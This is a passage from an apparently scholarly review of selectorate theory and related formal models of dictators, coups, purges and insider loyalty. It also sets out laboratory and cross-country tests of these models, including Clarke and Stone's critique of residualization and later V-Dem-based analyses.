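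A possible uprising weakens insiders' loyalty in the same way a leader's illness does. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) explain in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that insiders can still defend the leader, but they can also join the rebels in the hope of keeping their privileges, or depose her themselves before the crowds do. Their reluctance to take risks for her makes an uprising more likely to succeed.

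Under the simplified condition, a 20 percent chance that a revolution will remove the leader before the next round raises the price of her insiders' loyalty at δ = 0.9 from 10 to 28 percent of revenue. She must pay this higher price just when she may also need money to placate the public.

A leader who fears a revolt more than a coup enlarges the winning coalition, which obliges her to provide more public goods and gives the public less reason to rebel. If she fears a coup more, she purges disloyal insiders and shrinks the coalition. The takeover threshold suggests another reason to purge, though it is not part of the original argument. When W/S is near zero, shrinking the coalition hardly changes the total paid to insiders. Cutting twelve insiders to six therefore doubles the pay of those who stay and raises the chance of a successful takeover needed to tempt any of them from 0.9 to 1.9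 percent. It also halves the number of people who could be tempted. But survivors who expect another purge will want more money, as in Zeilberger's model, so a leader gains most from a purge that everyone believes to be the last.

When both dangers are high, the leader has to risk one of them, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect institutions to swing unpredictably. A leader who is thought to be dying is a special case because she can gain support by enlarging the coalition and leave the drawbacks to her successor.

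Insiders do worst in a middle-sized coalition, so they can gain either from liberalisation or from a purge that spares them. The authors conclude that middle-sized coalitions are the ones that do not last. In a very small coalition, only a very large expansion would make up for the insiders' loss of exclusive rewards.

The extension also implies that outsiders will seldom see a coup coming, because leaders who notice the signs act on them and prevent most of the coups an observer could have predicted. A ruling group without coups may therefore be loyal, or it may have a leader who is quick to remove people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that their estimates of the risk of coups and revolts predict changes in institutions at least as well as actual coups and revolts do.

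### A leader who takes more than her share

In all these models the leader openly offers a payment and then pays it. Milan Svolik, in work from 2009 onwards, drops this assumption as well. In his models, a dictator has agreed to share power with his allies but is tempted to take more than his share, and the allies cannot see clearly whether he is doing so. They can punish him only by attempting a coup, which may fail. If they attempted one at every suspicion, they would often risk their lives when he had kept the agreement, so they let some suspicious acts pass.

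This lets the dictator gain power step by step. Each success makes a later coup less likely to work and the allies less willing to try one. Svolik calls the regime contested while the allies can still credibly threaten the dictator, and established once they no longer can. In Gehlbach and colleagues' summary, poor information about the dictator's actions and his inability to bind himself can together lead to one-man rule.

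Svolik's account and selectorate theory both predict that a ruler who survives the early years will be hard to remove, but they differ on what this means for insiders. In the 2002 selectorate model, a secure leader's insiders also have secure places, and they are loyal because they have something to lose. In Svolik's model, the leader becomes secure by depriving his allies of the means to resist. Such a regime looks stable when measured by the leader's years in office, even though the group that used to share power has lost it.

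Allies can resist a leader better if they can watch her together. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of a model by the economist Roger Myerson. A leader faces a challenge in each of two rounds and relies on two notables. She survives if both help, survives with probability λ if only one does, and falls if neither does. She is supposed to reward them after the first round, but by then they have already helped, so she may not do it.

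A numerical example shows how a council can change a leader's behaviour. Suppose that helping costs a notable 3 in each round, and that if the leader survives both rounds, each notable gains 4 and she gains 5. Two rounds of help cost a notable 6, so he needs a reward of 2 after the first round to make helping worthwhile. Let λ be 0.7. If the leader rewards both notables, she ends with 5−4 = 1. If she secretly cheats one, he stops helping, but the other doesn't know and carries on. She then survives with probability 0.7 and expects 0.7×5−2 = 1.5, so she cheats. Both notables can work this out beforehand, so they have no reason to help her. If a council lets each notable see what the other receives, both can desert her when she cheats either one. She would then end with nothing, so she pays both and survives.

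In this example the council helps only if λ lies between 0.6 and 0.75. A weaker leader needs both notables and would pay them both anyway. If the leader is stronger, each notable does best to help in the second round, however the leader has treated the other. Gehlbach and colleagues describe similar models in which a ruling party or a legislature lets insiders check whether the leader is keeping the bargain.

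Myerson's leader keeps her word because her supporters can desert her together. The 2002 game doesn't allow this joint punishment because its players ignore the past. A very small group may have this protection without any formal institution, since a dozen people who meet every week can easily find out how the leader treats each of them. The leader then has a reason to keep them from sharing this information.

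### Groups that purge their own members

Members of a ruling group can also remove one another without a leader directing them. In selectorate theory, a country's institutions determine the size of the winning coalition. In a 2008 model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, the members determine it by purging one another. Each member has some power, which might represent guns or followers. Any subgroup with more power than the rest of the group can eliminate the rest. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so everyone would like fewer and weaker colleagues. Nobody can make a binding promise not to purge again.

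A group is stable, or self-enforcing, if it contains no smaller group that is itself stable, has the power to eliminate the others and would gain by doing so. Because a group's stability depends on which smaller groups are stable, it can be worked out from the smallest group upwards. One person alone is stable, but two people are stable only if they are equally powerful, because otherwise the stronger eliminates the weaker.

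In a group of three people with power 3, 4 and 5, any two could eliminate the third. But the stronger of the remaining two would then eliminate the weaker, who foresees this and refuses to take part. This is true of every possible pair, so all three survive. None of them is loyal to anyone. Each protects a colleague he would otherwise rob, because that colleague's presence keeps him alive.

A fourth member with power 10 upsets this balance. He is the strongest, but the other three have a combined power of 12 and can defeat him. They can safely eliminate him because they form a stable group without him. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin compare this to the fate of Lavrenty Beria, the Soviet security chief whom his colleagues in the leadership eliminated after Stalin's death. With Stalin as a fifth member with power 20, the group is stable. The other four could defeat him, 22 to 20, but the member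 with power 10 has reason to refuse because he would be eliminated next.

If all members have nearly equal power and a majority is enough for a purge, the same reasoning implies that groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. Each size is one more than twice the one before it. A group of any other size shrinks to the nearest stable size below.

| Members with nearly equal power | Members left after the purges |
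|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 |
| 8 to 14 | 7 |
| 15 | 15 |

A junta of twelve such officers would lose its five strongest members, because the seven weakest together have a majority and each gets a larger share if the strong ones go. A death can also upset a group of stable size. If one of seven members dies, the remaining six shrink to three, and if one of three dies, one person soon rules alone.

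Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, an earlier version of the model, conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. The exact series of stable sizes is less reliable than this general idea. If members have exactly equal power, the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4 and 8, because neither member of a pair can defeat the other. If a purge needs more than two-thirds of the group's power, nearly equal members are stable in groups of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. More of the small sizes are stable when a purge requires more agreement.

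The model also assumes that a purge uses no resources and always succeeds, and that the survivors can rule as well as the full group did. The last assumption fails in selectorate theory, where a leader who needs twelve supporters falls if she has eleven. Seven officers might therefore hesitate to eliminate five colleagues whose regiments they need to control the country. The five are much less protected if the seven can appoint obedient replacements. In that case, the large selectorate that helps a leader replace insiders would also help insiders replace one another.

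In both models, insiders hold back because they fear being dropped later. An insider refuses a challenger's bribe because the challenger may drop him, and a member of the trio refuses to join a purge because his partner would drop him afterwards. This fear always helps the leader in the selectorate model, but in the coalition model it protects whoever is needed, which may not include the most powerful member.

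### Loyal subordinates and able ones

A ruler can make herself safer from her insiders by choosing less capable ones. Egorov and Sonin made this argument in 2011 with a model of dictators and their viziers, or chief deputies. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. A deputy who can judge the strength of the ruler's enemies well makes her safer if he is honest, but he is also better at judging when he would gain by betraying her.

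Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, offer a newer version. The ruler is vulnerable in some rounds but does not know which. She always survives if she takes costly precautions, but she falls if she is vulnerable and takes none. Her deputy receives a signal about the danger, and a more competent deputy receives a more accurate signal. He can report it truthfully and collect his wage, or tell her that she is safe and hope for a reward from her successor.

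Suppose that a ruler is vulnerable in one round out of five, and that a successor would pay a traitor twice his present wage. Her deputy gains by betraying her if he thinks she is more likely than not to be vulnerable. When a deputy who is right 90 percent of the time sees a warning, the probability that she is vulnerable is 69 percent, so he betrays her. For a deputy who is right only 60 percent of the time, it is 27 percent, so he reports the warning. The ruler then falls in 20 percent of rounds with the able deputy and in 8 percent with the mediocre one. An able deputy who stayed honest would reduce the risk to 2 percent, but she would have to pay him about 40 percent more to keep him honest. In Egorov and Sonin's model, she cannot observe how much a deputy sympathises with the opposition, so she does not know what his loyalty would cost.

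Egorov and Sonin connect the choice between loyalty and competence with repression. A ruler who has repressed her opponents can expect harsher treatment if she falls, so survival matters more to her and she accepts worse advice in return for loyalty. Over time she ends up among people who do not know enough to warn her. Egorov and Sonin give the invasion of Ukraine as an example and report that Putin gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. They add that dictators such as Nicholas II and Saddam Hussein entered disastrous wars because their advisers failed them, not because anyone betrayed them. They concede that someone could have defended each of these decisions at the time, which makes the theory hard to test on such cases. However, several studies in different settings have confirmed that rulers trade competence for loyalty.

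Selectorate theory leaves out this trade-off. In the 2002 model, insiders supply only support, so a leader loses nothing by choosing the ones she likes best. If she also needs them to command armies and run ministries, the W people who like her best may not be the most able. A large selectorate then helps her in another way, because it contains more people who are both able and well disposed to her.

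Shih, Zhang and Liu, in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, reach a different conclusion for rulers whose regimes face dangers that could destroy them. Such a ruler always prefers an able lieutenant to a mediocre one, provided that she can purge him later. Each crisis he solves gives him more followers and more control over the institutions he works with, and after enough crises he can overthrow her. Just before that point, neither can be sure of winning, and the outcome may be a purge, a coup or a civil war.

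Peace is also possible. If the ruler and her lieutenant have different skills and each expects to need the other's in the next crisis, neither moves against the other, even when the lieutenant could win. Shih and colleagues therefore do not treat a powerful insider as a sign of instability in itself. They also find that conflict is less likely when the loser of a power struggle can count on a tolerable life afterwards, and suggest that the generous pensions Deng Xiaoping gave senior Chinese officials, including some he had purged, had this effect. This is the opposite of the deterrent calculated earlier. Harsh penalties discourage an insider from starting a fight but also give both sides more reason to strike first.

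Gehlbach describes a model, which he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which a ruler's deputy can seize power. Rulers generally choose a deputy who is neither too able nor too incompetent. Gehlbach's example is Vyacheslav Molotov, who served Stalin and lacked Trotsky's brilliance. Only a very capable ruler can risk a very capable deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey. A ruler does best with no deputy if he is too incompetent to count on winning a fight, or if his office is so profitable that any deputy would covet it. A leader with a tiny coalition and a vast selectorate holds such a profitable office, because she can pay her insiders little and keep an enormous surplus. Gehlbach's example of a ruler without a deputy is Idi Amin, who often served as his own minister of defence.

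## Laboratory and cross-country tests of the theory

The models differ on how safe a small ruling group is, and researchers have tested selectorate theory in two ways. Some have asked volunteers to play leaders and citizens under rules that require few or many supporters. Others have scored countries on W and S and compared their policies and what happened to their rulers over decades. In the experiments, researchers know exactly how many supporters each leader needs, but the stakes are small. Those who compare countries can study real rulers but have to infer the size of a coalition from a country's institutions.

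### Leaders and citizens in the laboratory

The political scientist Andrew Bausch ran two experiments on the theory. *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2014) compared leaders under democratic and autocratic rules. The democratic leaders invested more in public goods, and their citizens were better off on average, while the autocratic leaders earned more for themselves. These results fit the theory. Bausch also let the groups compete, because his model implied that democracies could use their members' skills better in war. He found some evidence that democratic groups organised more efficiently, but they did not win a higher share of their conflicts.

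The second experiment, reported in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2015), bears more directly on loyalty. Each leader played a game against other groups, distributed the winnings within her own group and then stood for reselection. Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to pay particular citizens. Under the small-coalition rule, people who had supported the leader received more private goods in later rounds than people who had not, but past support brought no later benefit under the large-coalition rule. Small-coalition leaders also increased their own payoffs over time, which Bausch interprets as a sign that they narrowed their coalitions after consolidating power.

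Steady payment of past supporters matches the 2002 model but complicates its account of loyalty, which depends on a successful challenger dropping most of the people who helped him win. If new leaders in the experiment favoured their own early backers, as small-coalition leaders did in general, a defector's chance of a lasting place was better than W/S, the ratio of coalition size to selectorate size. Leaders who return favours may therefore hold their own coalitions together while making it easier for a rival to recruit from them.

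Both experiments mainly compare small coalitions with large ones. To test the loyalty norm separately, an experimenter would hold W constant and vary S. Suppose that a leader needs two supporters and that δ is 0.9, which an experimenter can arrange by announcing a 90 percent chance of another round. By the simplified condition, the leader should have to spend 15.6 percent of revenue on insiders in a selectorate of five, 11.0 percent in a selectorate of twenty, and 10 percent in a selectorate of millions. A selectorate of twenty should therefore be enough to produce most of the effect that the model predicts for a very large one.

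Violence is hard to imitate in a laboratory. A participant who backs the losing side goes home with less money but cannot be imprisoned, whereas fear of punishment does much to deter real plotters. The experimenter also guarantees that a leader who fails to win reselection gives up her post, while a dictator who has lost his supporters may have to be removed by force. Bausch's results are therefore good evidence about how leaders divide money when they need few supporters, but weaker evidence about how long a ruler with a secret police can last.

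### Scoring countries on W and S

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tests the theory using a value of W and S for each country in each year. Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2006 draft, published 2008) reports that both measures combine components of the Polity score, which political scientists use to rate how democratic countries are, with a yes-or-no variable from Arthur Banks's data. W can take five values and S can take three. The 2003 book calls the measures "crude and primitive", but good enough to show whether politics broadly follows the theory.

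These scores are positions on a scale, not counts of people. The five values of W can't distinguish a ruler who needs 12 supporters from one who needs 1,200 if their countries' institutions look equally closed. The three values of S barely capture the difference between a pool of thirty officers and a pool of 12 million citizens, a difference central to the theory's account of why juntas fall apart.

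The book also used the ratio W/S to measure the loyalty norm. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone found that the book's W and W/S correlated at 0.99, so only about 2 percent of the variation in one is independent of the other. They treat the two as statistically identical. Any pattern that seems to show insiders growing more loyal as the pool of replacements grows could equally reflect the size of the coalition alone, so the 2003 data could not isolate the loyalty norm.

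Both measures also correlated at 0.8 with democracy, as expected, since they share components with a democracy score. The book anticipated the criticism that W is a stand-in for democracy, and argued that W and W/S predicted outcomes better than democracy did when a regression included all three. If that is right, the two measures capture the part of democracy that produces its benefits.

### What happened when democracy went back in

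Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran the book's regressions and disputed this claim. The disagreement is about a technique called residualization. Countries with large coalitions also tend to be richer and more democratic, so an ordinary regression of government spending on W, democracy and income estimates the effect of W from the variation in W that democracy and income do not explain.

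*The Logic of Political Survival* first uses W and S to predict each country's democracy score and keeps the residuals, the part of the score that W and S do not predict. It then puts these residuals into the main regression in place of democracy, and does the same with income. The residuals are uncorrelated with W by construction, so the regression attributes to W any explanatory power that W and democracy share. Clarke and Stone prove that the estimated effect of W is then exactly what it would be if the regression left out democracy entirely. When they regress spending on W alone, the coefficient on W is 7.76, and adding the democracy residuals does not change it.

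The size of the error follows a simple formula. For one control variable,

reported effect of W = corrected effect of W + γβ,

where γ is the amount by which the control rises with W, and β is the control's own effect on the outcome. In the book's regression for national savings, the democracy score rises by 1.01 for each unit of W and has an effect of −7.74, which makes an error of −7.82. The logarithm of income rises by 3.69 for each unit of W and has an effect of 6.24, which makes an error of 23.04. Together the two errors add 15.22 to the effect of W. Take that away from the reported 12.64 and the result is −2.58, the coefficient that Clarke and Stone obtained when they used the original variables.

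| Outcome | Effect of W in the book | Effect of W with democracy and income included |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending (share of GDP) | 2.32 | −4.47 |
| Savings | 12.64 | −2.58 |

The result for savings is no longer statistically significant. The result for spending is significant, but larger coalitions are associated with lower spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a larger selectorate lowers spending, but larger selectorates are associated with more spending in both the book's own regression, where the coefficient on selectorate size (S) is 3.10, and the corrected one, where it is 4.35.

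Clarke and Stone repeated the exercise for the 70 coefficients on W and W/S in chapters 4 and 5 of the book. Twenty-eight lost statistical significance and five became significant with the opposite sign, together 47 percent of the total. The book's method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70 cases. For example, life expectancy in the book was nearly 13.5 years higher under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, a difference that Clarke and Stone estimated was more than four times too high. The results that survived include those for investment, trade, doctors and measles immunisation, where the corrected effects were if anything stronger. Those that did not survive include the results presented in the book as most important, on government spending, economic growth, civil liberties and political rights.

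Clarke and Stone's criticism also rests on a test using a measure of W/S from G. Bingham Powell's work, which they considered more appropriate than the book's crude measures. Of the 29 results, ten were significant and contradicted the theory, seventeen were insignificant and two supported it. They still allow that the theory may be right and the data at fault.

In private correspondence with Clarke and Stone, the book's authors defended their method by arguing that democracy is itself a product of W. If large coalitions bring about a free press and open elections, a regression that holds those things constant will hide part of the effect of large coalitions. This is a reasonable concern, but residualization does not address it. The regression can omit democracy if it is only a channel through which W works, but must include it if it also has effects of its own. Omitting it gives an estimate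 of the effect of everything that comes with a large coalition, whereas the book claimed to have measured the effect of coalition size apart from the rest of democracy.

The corrected regressions are not a clean test of coalition size either. W is built from parts of a democracy score and the variable from Banks. When a regression also includes the whole score, the remaining variation in W comes largely from that variable and from differences in how the two indices weight the same components. A negative coefficient on this remainder is weak evidence of what would happen if a ruler needed more supporters. *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, a reply by the book's four authors in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, used new tests to try to separate the effects of W from those of other elements of democracy. Both sides had therefore accepted that this separation was the main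 problem.

All of this concerns chapters about policy. The theory argues that leaders with small coalitions can pay their supporters cheaply and that they stay in office longer. The second claim needs evidence about tenure.

### Twice as long in office

The theory's best-known evidence on tenure is that autocrats last, on average, about twice as long as democratic leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cited it in 2008 alongside the book's claim that people in democracies live about 14 years longer. Clarke and Stone found a figure close to that 14-year estimate to be several times too high.

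The difference in tenure between autocrats and democratic leaders is large and plausible, but it could have several causes. Many democracies limit how many terms a leader may serve, and all hold periodic elections, so some popular leaders leave office while their supporters are still loyal. The average for autocrats also combines kings, generals and party secretaries, whose selectorates differ enormously in the theory. The difference supports the claim that rulers who need few supporters last longer than those who need many. It does not show whether a ruler with a vast pool of replacement supporters outlasts one with a small pool, which is the comparison the loyalty norm rests on.

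Gallagher and Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, go further and argue that flaws in the measurement of W and S cast doubt on the book's findings about survival. They also object to using the two concepts in autocracies, and this objection adds to the measurement problem. Where a constitution has no working rule for replacing the ruler, a researcher can estimate W in two ways. One is to look at formal institutions, as Polity does, but these matter little in such countries. The other is to find out whose desertion brought a ruler down and call those people the winning coalition, but then the theory cannot be proved wrong, because every fallen ruler will turn out to have lost the support he needed.

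Gallagher and Hanson conclude that selectorate theory is a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule. This seems a fair judgement of the 2003 tests. It is less damaging to the models, which may describe a real dictatorship well even if outsiders cannot measure its coalition.

### A continuous index of coalition size

In 2022, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith introduced a replacement for the old W. It draws on V-Dem, a project that combines the judgements of country experts about political institutions in almost every country since 1789. The new index averages four items:

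- how independent the body that monitors elections is
- how independent opposition parties are
- how few barriers keep people from taking part in political parties
- how open the succession is, with low scores for hereditary, military and single-party rule

They put the four items on a common scale, average them and rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. The index takes thousands of values instead of five, so it can detect small reforms and gradual decay that the old one missed.

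Finer gradations do not bring the index much closer to a count of coalition members, because three of its four items concern elections and parties. If a dictator who depends on a dozen generals lets a few tame opposition parties register before a rigged election, the experts may well raise her country's score, although the same generals keep her in power. In the theory, she has at most enlarged the selectorate, which would let her pay the generals less for their loyalty. Neither the index nor the regressions that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith ran with it include a separate measure of S, so the regressions can provide some evidence about W but none about W/S.

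The analysis covers about 7,500 country-years in 164 countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated each country's yearly chance of a leader change, an attempted or successful coup, and a revolution. Their model allowed each chance to rise and then fall as W grows, and allowed this pattern to vary with protest and with the leader's health and time in office. They also compared each country with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences such as geography or colonial history. As a result, countries whose institutions never change add almost nothing to the estimate for W.

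They found that the risks of coups and revolutions are highest in the middle of the scale. The risk of leader change also peaks there for new leaders, but not for long-serving ones. The table shows what their coefficients imply for a healthy leader in a year with average protest and no economic growth. Each entry is the difference in annual risk, in percentage points, from a leader at the bottom of the scale (W = 0) with the same time in office.

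| W on the new index | Leader change, after 1 year | Leader change, after 10 years | Coup, after 1 year | Coup, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +14 | 0 | +7 | +6 |
| 0.4 | +20 | +3 | +11 | +9 |
| 0.6 | +18 | +9 | +10 | +9 |
| 0.8 | +9 | +18 | +5 | +7 |
| 1.0 | −8 | +30 | −3 | +2 |

New leaders at the bottom and top of the coalition-size scale are about equally likely to leave office, and both are safer than those in the middle. After ten years, a leader at the top is 30 percentage points more likely to leave office in a given year than one at the bottom, no doubt partly because of term limits and voters tiring of incumbents. Attempted and successful coups are most common in the middle throughout leaders' tenures, which fits the theory's claim that insiders in medium-sized coalitions have the most to gain from changing the system.

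The regressions explain only 3 to 6 percent of the year-to-year variation within countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that this follows from the theory, because leaders who see a threat act before it materialises. But the regressions would also forecast poorly if the theory had little to do with coups. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore looked for evidence of leaders' precautions by using the estimated risks to predict how the index would change over the following years.

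As expected, the index of coalition size falls by about 0.04 when the estimated risk of a coup is 10 percentage points higher, and rises by about 0.014 when the estimated risk of a revolution is 10 points higher. In a more flexible version of the analysis, leaders with medium-sized coalitions respond to the danger of a coup by shrinking the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these contractions purges, but they observe only a falling score for parties, elections and succession. That score can fall without any change in the cabinet, for example when a ruler bans a party, and it can stay the same when she arrests half her ministers.

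In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested a prediction about how leaders' sources of revenue affect their response to threats. A ruler who depends on taxing people's work has to let them work productively, which limits how far she can cut public goods. Oil income and foreign aid remove this limit. They found that governments with such income responded to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while governments without it provided more public goods and democratised. A small coalition is therefore easier to keep when revenue does not depend on the population.

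### Do insiders become cheaper over time?

The learning model of Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita implies that a leader gives smaller rewards as her insiders become surer of their places. In a 2023 version of their study, Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, using the new index for W. They measured public goods by how fairly a government provides public services to different political groups, and private goods by the extent of public sector corruption. They added freedom of assembly as a third kind of benefit because it helps citizens organise. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and "total rewards" is the sum of the three.

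Total rewards fall by about 0.05, or 13 percent of a standard deviation, between a leader's first and tenth years in office. Coalition size has a much larger effect. Moving from 0.4 to 0.8 on the coalition-size index raises total rewards by about 0.34, roughly one standard deviation. Public goods decline with tenure, and private goods make up a growing share of the remaining rewards. Press restrictions and torture increase, while a broader scale of political terror shows no significant change.

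Insiders enjoy all three kinds of benefit, but only the private one is theirs alone. Melnick and colleagues do not report a separate result for private benefits, but it can be approximated from their other results because the effects on the three parts must add up to the effect on the total. For each unit increase in the logarithm of tenure, the total falls by 0.021, public goods fall by 0.008 and freedom of assembly falls by 0.019, so corruption, the private part, must rise by about 0.006. The decline in total rewards comes entirely from services and freedoms that everyone shares. This is consistent with the model, in which a leader who shifts towards private goods may give insiders more of them while spending less overall. But the results do not show that insiders receive less money over time.

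By the same calculation, freedom of assembly accounts for about 80 percent of the strong effect of coalition size. The index of coalition size (W) combines expert ratings of parties, elections and succession, and freedom of assembly is another expert rating from the same project. Countries that let opposition parties operate usually let people hold meetings too. Much of the effect may therefore reflect a relationship between two aspects of political freedom, so the association with public services, at about two-fifths of a standard deviation, is a better guide to how coalition size affects policy.

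Melnick and colleagues repeated the analysis while comparing each leader only with their own record in other years, which rules out the possibility that long-lasting leaders were simply stingier from the start. Freedom of assembly still declined and torture still increased. The other results kept their direction but lost statistical significance, which is unsurprising because the average leader lasts only about four years. Melnick and colleagues did not test their model's prediction that long-serving leaders face less danger of removal.

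### The smallest coalitions

The evidence is thinnest for the regimes that matter most to the fragmentation argument, those in which a ruler depends on perhaps a dozen people, because they all score near the bottom of both indices. Comparing W = 0 with W = 0.4 on the new index shows that closed regimes have fewer coups than half-open ones. This supports the theory's claim that very small coalitions are more stable than medium-sized ones, but the comparison does not show whether a ruler with ten essential supporters is safer than one with a hundred.

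The coefficients in the 2022 study can also be used to test whether leaders with small coalitions become safer as they sort their supporters. If they do, the risk of losing office should fall with tenure most clearly where W is smallest. The estimated risk falls with tenure for leaders between about 0.08 and 0.63 on the index. The drop is largest at about 0.35, where the annual chance of leader change is some 10 percentage points lower after ten years in office than after one. At the very bottom of the index, the estimated risk rises slightly with tenure, though the increase could easily be due to chance.

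A similar gap appears with illness. If insiders stay loyal because they expect years of private rewards, a dying leader should lose them fastest where private rewards matter most, in the smallest coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count a leader as sick if she will die of a chronic disease within five years. In the middle of the coalition-size scale, illness raises the annual risk of a coup by about 6 points. At the bottom, the estimated risk is 9 points lower for a sick leader than for a healthy one, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Rulers of closed regimes may be better at hiding their illnesses or quicker to remove people who might exploit them. Something other than expected rewards, such as fear or family ties, may also keep their insiders loyal.

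Neither result is strong evidence on its own. The method fits a smooth curve to all countries, so the estimate for the smallest coalitions depends partly on countries with mid-sized ones. Leader change also includes natural deaths, which end many long reigns, and the regressions control only imperfectly for age and health. Records of how each ruler left office distinguish these deaths from coups and revolts.

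The effect of a leader change on the system is easier to see. In the smallest coalitions, a leader's departure raises the index by about 0.12 over the surrounding three years, compared with about 0.04 for a coalition at 0.4. It also roughly quadruples the variance, making the direction of change much less predictable. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe leader change in very small coalitions as a large and generally liberalising influence. In more open systems, it has little effect on institutions. A closed regime may therefore be stable while its ruler remains in power and change a great deal when she leaves, whether or not her insiders ever moved against her.

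## Records of how rulers fall and how long insiders last

Political scientists have compiled lists of dictators, regimes and cabinet ministers to study who removed a ruler and what happened to the people around her, because a country's score for parties and elections doesn't include this information. These lists bear on selectorate theory's claims that a ruler with few supporters and many possible replacements for them is hard to remove, and that her insiders can count on keeping their places.

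### Who removes dictators

Milan Svolik, who modelled how dictators gradually escape their allies' control, also counted 303 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means after 1946. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratise 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. These figures exclude rulers who died naturally or left under the regime's own rules.

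The figure shows that insiders are the main danger to a dictator, but not how great the danger is. Estimating that requires knowing how many years dictators ruled without a successful coup. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, lists 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, with a combined 4,587 years of rule. Dividing Svolik's 205 coups by that number gives one successful coup for every 22 years, or about 4.5 percent a year. This is a rough estimate because the two lists do not cover exactly the same countries and dates. At that rate, a dictator would have a better than 95 percent chance of avoiding a successful coup in any one year, and a 37 percent chance of falling to one within ten years.

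Insiders can cause a larger share of removals in one regime than in another even when they pose less risk to its ruler. Suppose a ruler in a closed regime faces a 2 percent yearly risk of a coup and a 0.5 percent risk of removal by any other means, while a ruler in a looser regime faces a 6 percent risk of each. Insiders cause 80 percent of removals in the closed regime and half in the looser one, but the closed regime's ruler faces only a third of the coup risk. Where citizens cannot vote a ruler out and have little hope of a successful revolt, insiders will cause most of the few removals that happen. Svolik's 68 percent is therefore compatible with either very loyal or very disloyal insiders.

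The people who carry out coups are not always insiders in the theory's sense. In Liberia in 1980, Master Sergeant Samuel Doe and other low-ranking soldiers killed the president and took power. Few people would have put Doe in the president's winning coalition the day before. Other coups overlap with uprisings, as when generals remove a president because crowds have filled the capital. Svolik's count thus probably overstates how often members of a winning coalition turned on a leader who could still pay them.

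### Juntas, royal families and ruling parties

Geddes and her coauthors define a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and influences policy. A regime can therefore survive a change of leader. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from the same inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. In Iran, by contrast, clerics set up a different regime after protests drove out the Shah in 1979. About 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

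Under selectorate theory, a junta should be fragile because it draws its few members from a small pool of officers, which weakens the loyalty norm. Juntas do fall quickly. According to Geddes and colleagues, the leader of a military regime has a 16 to 20 percent chance of losing office in a given year, depending on the list of leaders used and not counting natural deaths and foreign invasions. They put the regime's own chance of ending at about 13 percent a year. Leaders of military regimes lose office more often than leaders of any other kind of dictatorship, mostly because other officers remove them.

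*Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* reaches a similar result with different data, covering 1950 to 2000. Half of military regimes disappeared within five years, which matches a yearly risk of 13 percent. Half of single-party regimes disappeared within about 30 years, and half of the regimes in which a dominant party let others compete disappeared within about 20. The article also reports how often each kind of regime became another kind from one year to the next. The last column below shows how long it would take for half the regimes to disappear if that yearly chance stayed the same.

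| Regime | Selectorate in the theory | Yearly chance of becoming another kind | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | small | 2.9% | 23 years |
| Single party | large | 5.0% | 14 years |
| Dominant party with legal rivals | large | 6.6% | 10 years |
| Military | small | 10.4% | 6 years |

Party regimes look much less durable in the yearly rates than in the survival estimates, partly because their risk of change varied over time. Single-party regimes seldom changed in their first ten years, and many legalised rival parties at about the same time in the 1990s. The yearly rates for military regimes may also miss coups in which one military government overthrew another. Juntas are the least durable by both calculations, but the gap between them and single-party regimes could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold.

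Monarchies are a problem for the theory's explanation. The theory puts them in the same category as juntas, yet only about 5 percent of kings lose office each year and about 2 percent of monarchies end. Party leaders, who have far more possible replacements for their insiders, lose office slightly more often than kings. If selectorate size were the main influence on survival, monarchs would be nearly as insecure as generals and much less secure than party leaders.

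The formal model can explain this only through differences in patience. *Credible Power Sharing* attributes the stability of monarchies partly to royal relatives who expect to benefit from the throne for a long time. Under the simplified loyalty condition, twelve princes drawn from a family of thirty, with a discount factor of 0.99, would cost the king only 1.7 percent of revenue. Insiders with a discount factor of 0.5 would cost 50 percent even if millions of people could replace them. Patience may explain why princes and generals differ, but if it does, the fall of juntas is not evidence about the selectorate.

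Officers may also have less to lose, because military governments that face an economic crisis or mass protest often negotiate a return to the barracks, where their members still have careers. In the earlier example of twelve officers drawn from thirty, the leader had to pay each one 1.56 million dollars a round, assuming anyone she dropped would get nothing. If each could count on half a million a round outside the government, she would have to pay 1.98 million. A courtier or party boss who has never had another career would be cheaper to keep.

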